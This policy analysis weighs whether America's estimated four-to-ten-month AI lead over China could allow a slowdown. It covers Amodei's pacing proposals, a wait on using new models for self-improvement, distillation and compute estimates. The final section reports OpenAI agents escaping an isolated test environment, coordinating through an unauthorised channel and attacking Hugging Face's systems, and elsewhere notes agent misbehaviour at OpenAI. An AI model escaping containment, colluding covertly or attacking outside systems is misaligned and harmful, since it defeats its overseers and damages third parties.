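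China's first response was hostile. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan* reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI. This hostility was predictable, because Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to restrict China's chips, but it doesn't rule out an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he welcomed the steps the White House had since taken to set up an incident hotline with China.

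### A speed limit in days

Part 2 proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most definite of the five, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks today's systems can't do this but systems in the near future might.

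Under the proposed law, a company that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. People would study the new model during the wait, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. According to Freedom Bunker, safety work is exempt, so the new model can still be used for safety research during those 14 days.

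If each model has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four. Anthropic's voluntary rule would therefore do little to stop the runaway process Amodei worries about, while the proposed law could slow it a good deal.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks 85 km/h would be a more accurate figure for Amodei's proposal, and he himself wants the car to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the capability level that concerns him.

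His six generations make it possible to estimate the total delay. Research continues during the wait because the company can still use its previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − 1/k) days. If k = 2, the delay is half the wait. The last column shows the upper limit, which assumes no useful research during the wait.

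| Wait after each model | Delay over six generations if k = 2 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 18 months |

Häggström's complaint about the voluntary rule seems fair given these numbers. The legal version is more serious, and at its upper limit it would provide the extra year that Amodei wants. But the law would bind only American companies, so if Chinese progress continued unchanged, a delay of six to nine months would use up most or all of a lead of six to 12 months. To stay within Amodei's ceiling, the law would need to shorten the waits as the lead shrank.

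Freedom Bunker also argues that 60 to 90 days is a large share of any company's lead. That is true of a company's lead over domestic rivals if it waits alone. If a law made every American company wait, their ranking would mostly stay the same, and the lead at risk would be their lead over China.

Apart from this, the speed limit has most of what a testable condition needs. It applies whenever a company trains a model that advances the frontier, specifies what the company may not do, and ends after a set number of days. Nobody has to measure the lead. The main uncertainty is who decides whether a model "advances the frontier", since a company could avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

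Industry objections to the proposed wait concern its scope and the regulator. Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but raises the concern that fear of self-improvement is producing policies that treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous. The proposed wait is broader than its stated target because it would prevent engineers from using a new model as an ordinary research tool, even if they checked all of its work. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

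### Thresholds for going further

The last of the five principles, pacing the frontier, comes closest to a general slow-down condition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. A company would have to wait until it met a threshold, so the same threshold would determine both when it slowed down and when it could resume. The article's summary gives no values for the thresholds.

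The principle on testing would give the government a way to enforce such a rule. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, says that officials could, after a defined administrative process, block training and internal use as well as commercial release if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air objects that Anthropic has close ties to many of the people who would evaluate the risk. Even readers who trust those evaluators would want to know how much risk is unacceptable.

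Safety thresholds could conflict with the September ceiling. Suppose America is nine months ahead and companies need 18 months to meet a threshold. The threshold would require them to wait 18 months, but the ceiling would limit the wait to nine. A law that included both would have to specify which takes priority. If the ceiling did, companies would go ahead with systems that hadn't met the threshold, and if the threshold did, China could take the lead.

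Anthropic's voluntary steps are more modest. Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off risk assessments before more powerful training runs. The company is holding back new frontier releases until it can detect misuse better, and has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months, close to the quarter in Amodei's 2025 example. But other research continues in the meantime, so the delay probably slows Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it judges that its security and alignment work is still unsatisfactory by January.

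Anthropic's own policy may also become relevant soon. Hyperdimensional quotes a filing in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Even if that definition is also the test for a "highly capable" model, the "significant lead" clause would probably not oblige Anthropic to delay. The clause would require clear evidence that no competitor was close, and American companies are only a few months apart.

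### "We would stop"

In Part 2, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is the strongest action that either essay mentions, and the promise doesn't depend on how far ahead Anthropic or America is.

However, this condition is very hard to meet. Anthropic would stop if it concluded that *nobody can* build AI safely. The promise doesn't cover the more likely failure, in which Anthropic believes AI can be built safely but is building it unsafely, because it is moving too fast or the methods aren't ready. Amodei also doesn't name any test result or incident that would change the company's mind. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents persuaded him to slow down, but he still believes AI can be built safely.

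In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of building frontier AI and setting an example on safety that other companies follow. This is a reason to expect Anthropic to keep that belief, since a company whose whole purpose rests on a belief will be slow to find evidence against it.

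Mowshowitz thinks even the "top" that Anthropic is aiming for is woefully inadequate. He also points out that Anthropic can set an example from second place. Amodei says much the same in a footnote, although he thinks the example is stronger when the leader sets it. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. These points weaken the safety case for Anthropic's own lead over other American companies. They matter less to the case for America's lead over China, which Amodei values mainly for other reasons.

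Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on China more than one might expect. By his account, Amodei says in Part 2 that America has other ways to restrain China, and that its advantage is already big enough for "reasonable precautions". This nearly answers how large the lead must be. If the present six to 12 months is enough, America doesn't need to reach two years first. But the claim covers only reasonable precautions and doesn't specify how long they could last. A single 60-day wait would use up little of a nine-month lead, while an extra year or two would be longer than the lead itself.

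### Trump, Bessent and Sacks

President Trump rejected the proposal a day after Amodei made it. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI wins." Kumari reports that he also said America was ahead of China and stressed the importance of staying ahead. By 15 September he had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). In these statements he did not say how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. If someone does "win AI", the winner could perhaps slow down afterwards. But Anthropic expects the contest to have no finish line, and in that case Trump's reasoning would never allow a slowdown.

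Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is easier to reconcile with pacing. In the 12 September essay, Amodei said he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" for America and the world. That claim rules out a delay longer than the lead but not a shorter one, so Amodei can accept it and still call for a slowdown. Someone who shares Bessent's fear might object that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. If it is between six and 12 months, a nine-month delay might give China the lead, but a three-month delay would not. The objection therefore supports a shorter maximum delay rather than a ban on slowing down.

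David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, puts the lead at six to nine months and says that every month counts, in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours. This is close to Amodei's own estimate, so the two men disagree about what to do with a lead of roughly the same size. If every month counts equally, giving up a month does as much harm with a 24-month lead as with a six-month one, and no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down. Sacks's position would imply a threshold only if he thought that additional months became less valuable beyond some point. In mid-September CoinGape reported his warning that America could lose the race. According to Freedom Bunker, he replied to Amodei's fears by saying that a man who truly believes frontier AI could end humanity should not be running Anthropic.

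Supporters of pacing can be just as vague about the number. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China is "too far behind", but did not say how far. Representative Greg Casar avoided the question in his 30 November response to Part 2, in which he promoted a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. A permanent US ban would eventually erase any lead if China kept developing such AI, so the ban's supporters must either persuade China to adopt it too or accept that China may build such a system first.

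## How large the lead is and what a slowdown would cost, autumn 2026

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and ten months behind the best American ones. What the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of that lead and on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies, which is much harder to measure.

### Recent estimates of the lead

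DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 had scored higher in April, so DeepSeek was at least seven months behind. Ten days after DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, whose Pro version scored 152.0. The 7.4-point difference gives a second estimate of the gap, about six months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Other groups chose different models or different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute based its estimate of four to seven months on models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. NDTV reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a newer Epoch AI comparison of GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

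| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
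| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Unlike the other figures, the open-weight figures show how soon anyone can download a model as good as today's best, which matters most to someone worried about misuse. They are only a rough guide to China's position, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and some open models are American. Not everyone who can download such a model can run it. Tom's Hardware reports that running Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open model, takes dozens of specialised chips in Mozilla's configuration. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top.

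### Why the estimates differ

All these figures depend on public release dates, so they leave out models that American companies are still using only internally. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. ChinaTalk allows two months for this difference, which would raise Epoch AI's average lead from seven months to nine.

Models also come out at intervals, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and this distorts any measurement of the lag taken on a single day. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one is six months behind when it comes out. The day before the next release, China's best public model is still the old one, so the measured lag is a year, even though the company has kept a steady pace.

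Whether the United States appears to lead can depend entirely on which tasks are compared. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead "gone" after Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the useful but narrow skill of building the parts of websites and apps that users see. An American government study in May had found a gap similar to Tveit Ihle's eight to ten months on private tests, according to Hindustan Times.

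A widely used ranking by the research firm Artificial Analysis moved just as sharply in the other direction, but the firm changed its tests in the meantime, so the earlier and later gaps aren't comparable. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. American companies had also released stronger models between the two reports.

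Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on a ChinaTalk podcast in September that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred talk of pacing to talk of a pause. If he is right, a slowdown condition with a threshold in months has a serious problem, because each side in a dispute could cite a respectable test. The figures above partly support him. They differ by a factor of about two, but all show the same side ahead, and Qian notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year. Existing tests could probably distinguish a 12-month lead from a four-month one, but could not reliably distinguish eight months from six.

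### From compute to months

IFP approached the question from the other end and asked how large a lead America *should* have, given its advantage in chips. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both report the estimate, which has these steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give a lead of about 13 months.
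3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which is like giving Chinese companies four times the chips.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months.

A simple rule reproduces these numbers, though IFP's own method may be more complicated. Let R be the American compute advantage, and suppose every doubling of R adds the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

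lead without distillation = 3.25 × log₂(R) months.

Four times the chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months, exactly the amount in step 3.

The result is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured, which is encouraging but not strong confirmation. IFP based its distillation estimate on limited evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1. If ChinaTalk is right that unreleased models add two months, the real lead is nearer nine months, and the calculated figure is about two and a half months too low.

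The answer also depends on which compute ratio is used. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The last column below applies the rule to each ratio.

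| What is compared | American advantage | Implied lead without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Production of AI computing power (80,000 Hours) | 50 times | 18 months |
| Leading AI companies (IFP) | 16 times | 13 months |
| The two countries (Parrack) | 9 times | 10 months |
| High-end capacity, 2025 (Federal Reserve) | 5 times | 8 months |
| One leading company in each country (Parrack) | 3.5 times | 6 months |

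IFP's ratio of 16 and Parrack's ratio of nine probably differ because IFP's figure is for AI companies, according to ChinaTalk, while Parrack compares countries. A country's total includes chips that its leading AI companies don't use. If those chips make up a larger share of China's total than of the US total, the ratio between countries will be smaller than the ratio between companies. The definitions aren't entirely clear, though, because 80,000 Hours applies the figure of 16 to the two countries, and IFP has elsewhere put the ratio between companies at about ten.

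The comparison between single companies, in the last row of the table, may be the right one, because one company trains each frontier model. Compute alone would then explain a lead of about six months, which is roughly what people observe, and China would be gaining almost nothing from distillation.

But that comparison fits some Chinese companies much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax combined. By the same rule, Zhipu should be at least 11 months behind, but it has recently been only four to seven months behind. So Zhipu seems to be getting substantial outside help. The evidence for such help is weaker for giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have far more chips.

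### How much China gains by following

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho considers three ways for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up. It could invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. He doubts that inventing methods favours the smaller company, since testing new ideas takes compute and richer companies can pay more for talent. Copying helps both sides, and it takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run.

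That leaves distillation, which Ho tentatively estimates is worth several times the compute, but less than ten times. Distilling R1 into smaller models reduced the compute needed severalfold on a set of hard science questions and at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, outperformed the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. If distillation is worth three to six times the compute, it is worth five to eight months under the rule above. IFP's figure of 6.5 months is in the middle of that range.

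Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gave a similar figure, telling Hindustan Times that the gap, then three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Lambert is more doubtful. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls most distillation fairly benign because companies often use another model just to clean up data they already have. He thinks the campaigns Anthropic reported had very mixed effects, although distillation can help a company catch up much faster in a particular area.

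Distillation is also only one kind of fast-following. American companies pay high prices for new datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

A follower that relies on copying may struggle to take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he did so partly because he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap but can hardly produce a model that surpasses Claude. Other reporting said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

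The gains from following may already be shrinking. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. The defences hide a model's reasoning, but a programmer who uses Claude can still see the edits it makes and the tests it runs, and a rival can train on those. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. A Reuters review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Chinese industry had widely adopted distillation.

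American officials have meanwhile made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that the two pressures together could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

### Cutting the leader's compute

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis examines two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies can put into research, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects America would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

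AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter measure of this kind. Its simplest option is a temporary, compulsory pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models.

The rule from IFP's figures gives a rough estimate of how much a partial cut in compute would shorten the lead. If American companies halved their compute, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight. Losing that one doubling would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, from 6.5 to 3.25. A cut of a quarter would shorten it by about 1.3 months. A cut of three quarters would eliminate the lead if following was still worth four times the compute. Following would probably be worth less by then, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

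This calculation treats the loss as a one-time loss. Parrack's figures suggest that it would keep growing, because a company with half its compute would work at about 70% of its former speed and lose 0.3 months of progress every month. After 11 months, the company would have lost more than the 3.25 months above. Treating the loss as one-time assumes that new methods keep arriving at the same rate however little compute American researchers have. That seems too optimistic for a long slowdown, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments.

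Parrack's estimate that a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart gives another way to check how much China depends on America. With only its own research, the Chinese company would make about 53% as much progress, and the American lead would grow by more than five months a year. Epoch AI's and the AI Security Institute's figures show no growth near that rate, so roughly 47% of Chinese progress would have to come from following American companies. This is close to IFP's estimate that distillation closes half the gap, though both estimates start from uncertain compute figures.

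Suppose the part of Chinese progress that comes from following American companies is proportional to American progress. If American companies slow to a fraction f of full speed, Chinese companies slow to 0.53 + 0.47f of theirs. With half their compute, American companies run at 0.7 of full speed and Chinese companies at 0.86. The lead then shrinks by 0.16 months every month, instead of the 0.3 months it would lose if Chinese companies stayed at full speed.

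| With a seven-month lead and American research at 70% speed | Months until parity | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| China continues at full speed | 23 | 7 months |
| China depends on America for 47% of its progress | 44 | 13 months |

On these assumptions, the leader can delay by 1.9 times the length of its lead, whatever speed it chooses. A seven-month lead could therefore give America the extra year that Amodei wants, though it would have no lead left at the end. The estimate could easily change, because stronger defences against distillation would make China less dependent on American progress. Those defences should also lengthen the lead, but more slowly.

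### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies build models at full speed but spend longer testing them for safety before release, for example an extra six months. The simple delay arithmetic does not cover this case well, because it assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and releases it at once, and a Chinese company matches it in month 7. Without a released model to follow, the Chinese company would have needed about 13 months. Now suppose the American company instead holds the model back until month 6.

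If the Chinese company had been relying entirely on its own research, it would still reach that level in month 7, and its model would come out only a month after the American one. But if it can start following only after the American release, it needs another seven months and gets there in month 13. The gap between public releases is then still seven months, while the gap between what the two companies have built has grown to 13 months.

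| Effect of the six-month hold on the Chinese company | Matches the model in | Gap from completion | Gap from public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Month 7 | 7 months | 1 month |
| Three months' delay | Month 10 | 10 months | 4 months |
| Six months' delay | Month 13 | 13 months | 7 months |

A hold longer than six months would delay the Chinese company little further, because it would reach the same point without help by about month 13.

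The middle row is probably the most realistic. A hold cuts off distillation of the new model, but research ideas still spread through blog posts, conversations and researchers who change jobs, and a spy can steal an unreleased model. In all three rows, though, the true lead is at least as long as before, so ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the lead and might widen it.

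The hold reduces the lead little because it doesn't slow AI development. The American company can use the finished model to build the next one during those six months. The hold gives testers and defenders more time before the public gets a model, but it does nothing about recursive self-improvement. It also would not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which IFP notes involved unreleased models.

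The companies would also lose some revenue by selling older models for longer. ChinaTalk thinks this revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese rivals. That seems plausible if the public gap stays near seven months, but less plausible if it falls to one month.

### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Parrack reaches a similar conclusion, based mainly on America's advantage in compute. He assumes that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds and asks only whether it would put national security at too much risk.

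He first argues that pacing may not slow progress much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Working at a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. This is possible, but a few bad months at one company can't show that a steadier pace would have saved time overall.

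Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal it, and that pacing would give companies time to improve their security. Because America has more compute, it could slow down and still do research as fast as China. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so it could match the counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its compute. If it instead used 57%, twice as much compute as its counterpart, it could do research about 1.4 times as fast. The rest could go to safety and security. He says America could increase its lead this way.

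That last claim holds only if China has largely stopped following. If the American company spent 57% of its compute, it would run at about 75% of full speed. On the assumptions above, its Chinese rival would run at 88%, so the American lead would shrink by about a month and a half each year. Parrack's plan therefore depends on better security, and the lead would probably shrink before the security work was finished.

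One of the three objections Parrack examines is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. His figures suggest that this would not be enough, because each leading American company could match half of China's total with a small fraction of its own compute. If that fraction is a quarter, each company has twice as much compute as all of China.

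An AI Futures Project analysis of the period to 2027 found that America would stay ahead even if China centralised almost all its compute and America hardly centralised at all. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to gather enough chips for one company to train at the frontier, not match America's total, and that it appears to have enough to match the largest American training runs of the time. CSIS expects this to become much harder by 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips.

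Another objection is that export controls could fail while America is slowing down. Under the rule from IFP's figures, the American lead would fall by about three months, half its current length, if China doubled its compute. But stricter controls could also lengthen the lead. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, mostly chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China lost all these American chips and could not replace them, the American compute advantage would triple and the lead would grow by about five months. Enforcement has worked in places. After Malaysia started to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. A cautious government would therefore make the slowdown depend on the compute ratio and return to full speed if the ratio fell too far.

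The last objection is that America could misjudge its position and let China get ahead by accident. This is a realistic danger because the estimates disagree so widely. Parrack's main argument is a partial answer, since even with equally good models America could run nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses (8.5 units to China's 0.5).

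At his research speeds, an American company could also recover from a small deficit. If it were two months behind and moving at 1.9 times China's speed, it would draw level in just over two months, and China would no longer have a more advanced model to copy. This would not hold if recursive self-improvement were already under way in China by then. A developer with better AI researchers might accelerate too quickly for its rival to catch up, even if the developer had fewer chips.

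### What a lead of six, 12 or 24 months would take

The compute rule can also work in reverse, giving the compute advantage that a desired lead would require. The larger figures extrapolate well beyond the evidence for the rule, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude.

| Lead | Compute advantage needed if distillation continues | Compute advantage needed if distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
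| 6 months | 14 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 52 times | 13 times |
| 24 months | 670 times | 170 times |

A six-month threshold is roughly equal to America's current lead. The lead meets that threshold on Epoch AI's average and on private tests, falls short on the open-weight figures, and is borderline in the AI Security Institute's range. Whether the country would have to slow down now would therefore depend on which measure was used.

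Epoch AI found a lead of four to 14 months for 2023 to 2025, and no estimate published since has reached 12 months. The closest is the upper end of Tveit Ihle's private tests, ten months, which rises to 12 with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. But policy could plausibly produce a 12-month lead. America's present 16-fold advantage would be enough if distillation stopped. If distillation continued, America would need an advantage of about 50-fold, which it would have if Chinese companies could use only chips made in China.

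Even if distillation ended, a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's target range, would require America to have over three times its present advantage in chip production and Chinese companies to lose access to foreign chips. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028, which leaves little time to meet these conditions before a slowdown would be most useful.

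## Whether the argument can ever call for caution

None of the people Qian asked in Washington could say how far ahead of China America must be before it can slow down. Qian inferred an unspoken answer from the range of policies meant to slow China down: "the larger, the better". If so, no lead is ever large enough, and Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

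### Choosing the measure that looks worst

Qian doubts that a better estimate of the lead would settle the matter, because American worries about China rest on much more than test scores. When the tests show America ahead, people point to other worries. Qian lists six, three about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about what happens afterwards (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models, and how widely people adopt AI).

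Qian concludes that each input would have little effect on progress at the frontier during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for missing chips. The extra raw data that China supposedly gets from its surveillance system would help mainly with pretraining. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining will take only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024.

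The evidence on talent is less conclusive. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, but that figure covers only people who had already moved. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them are staying there to work. Still, a slowdown of a few months would be over before new graduates could make much difference.

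People can make a slowdown much less likely by adding measures of the lead, even if they never change the number of months they ask for. Suppose an official will accept a slowdown only if America is comfortably ahead on all six measures, and the chance of that is 80% for each one, independently of the others. The chance of meeting the official's condition is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, compared with 80% for a single agreed measure.

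Bauschard also distrusts general claims about "the lead", but he responds by asking for more detail. He lists a dozen areas in which a country can lead, from cyber defence to robotics and technical education, and notes that the same country need not lead in all of them. To decide whether an advantage is important, he would ask whether it is offensive or defensive, works outside a benchmark, defeats the other side's countermeasures, can operate at scale, will last beyond the next model release, and affects more than one sector.

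Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead is the set of tasks a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. By this definition, both countries have one. For example, someone who needs to run a strong model on their own computers without asking the developer's permission may have to use a Chinese one. So America could not lead on every task while its companies keep their best models closed.

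Bauschard's questions are more useful for choosing a measure of the lead in advance than for judging a model that came out last week. Nobody can answer all of them about a model that new, so they could easily become another reason for delay. But an official who had chosen cyber offence as the measure in January would find it hard to cite China's electricity supply instead in June.

### No threshold, a moving one, or one out of reach

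The charge that the argument never calls for caution can mean three things: advocates have never said how large a lead would justify slowing down, they raise the threshold whenever America gets close, or they have set it too high for America to reach. Each claim needs its own test, because someone who has never named a threshold can't also have set it too high.

The table compares the main proposals on the five things a testable condition must state. One of the newer proposals is from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on common limits to their models' capability and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

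| Proposal | Measure | Threshold | Action | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Another project's chance of success within two years | 50%, as a typical case | Stop competing and help | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Lead in time, no test named | Two years, as an example | Delay, for example by six months | Not stated | Not stated |
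| Amodei's example, 2025 | Lead in time, no test named | Two years, as an example | Spend time on safety | Not stated | Six months at most |
| Greenblatt's Plan C, 2025 | None | None | Spend a lead of two to nine months | The company | Handover to AI systems |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Whether competitors will soon have a similar model | A "significant" lead | Delay development and deployment | Anthropic | A strong safety case, or loss of the lead |
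| Anthropic's target, May 2026 | Lead in time, no test named | 12 to 24 months | None | Not stated | Not applicable |
| IFP's "if-then" commitments, 2026 | Risk from automated AI research | To be set later | Consider moving staff and compute to safety | A government body writes the guidelines | Not stated |
| Amodei's ceiling, September 2026 | Lead over Chinese projects | None | Slowing down is allowed, not required | Not stated | The lead runs out |
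| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | Whether a new model advances the frontier | Any such model | Don't use it to build the next one | Not settled | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Amodei's pacing rule, November 2026 | Capability compared with safeguards | No values yet | Block training or deployment | Government | Better safeguards |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Perplexity and other measures | No values yet | Don't go beyond the limit | Not stated | A milestone in monitoring |

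The complaint that advocates state no threshold is mostly right about the size of the lead, since the only figures given are examples or a target that carries no obligation to slow down. Proposals triggered by a dangerous capability or a new model are more complete, though most still lack numbers. Amodei's speed limit comes closest to being complete.

The proposals in the table leave out who decides more often than any other detail. Anthropic's policy gives that decision to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race he wants to slow. Embedded evaluators could help. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has now followed Anthropic in agreeing to at least some form of them.

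There is less evidence that advocates keep raising the threshold, and Amodei's own figures fell. He spoke of two years in February 2025, and Anthropic's target in May 2026 started at 12 months. In September he called for a slowdown when the lead, by his November estimate, was rarely more than six to 12 months. However, the date given for the decisive period moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. Anthropic also loosened its own rule in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause.

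The accusation fits some politicians and lobbyists better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of Chinese competition as an argument against regulation to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes lobbyists who used the race with China to support a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The length of such a moratorium would not depend on the size of America's lead. But these people hadn't promised to be careful once America had a lead. They opposed the rules, and saying that America should "get further ahead first" is a more respectable way to do so.

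Whether America can reach the threshold depends on how long a lead it requires. America could probably not build a 24-month lead in time for it to be of much use. A 12-month lead is longer than any recent estimate, but better policy might achieve it. America already leads by six months on several measures, so if the threshold were six months, the argument would call for caution now, at least on those measures.

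### What made the companies pause in 2026

The companies' conduct is another test, since OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

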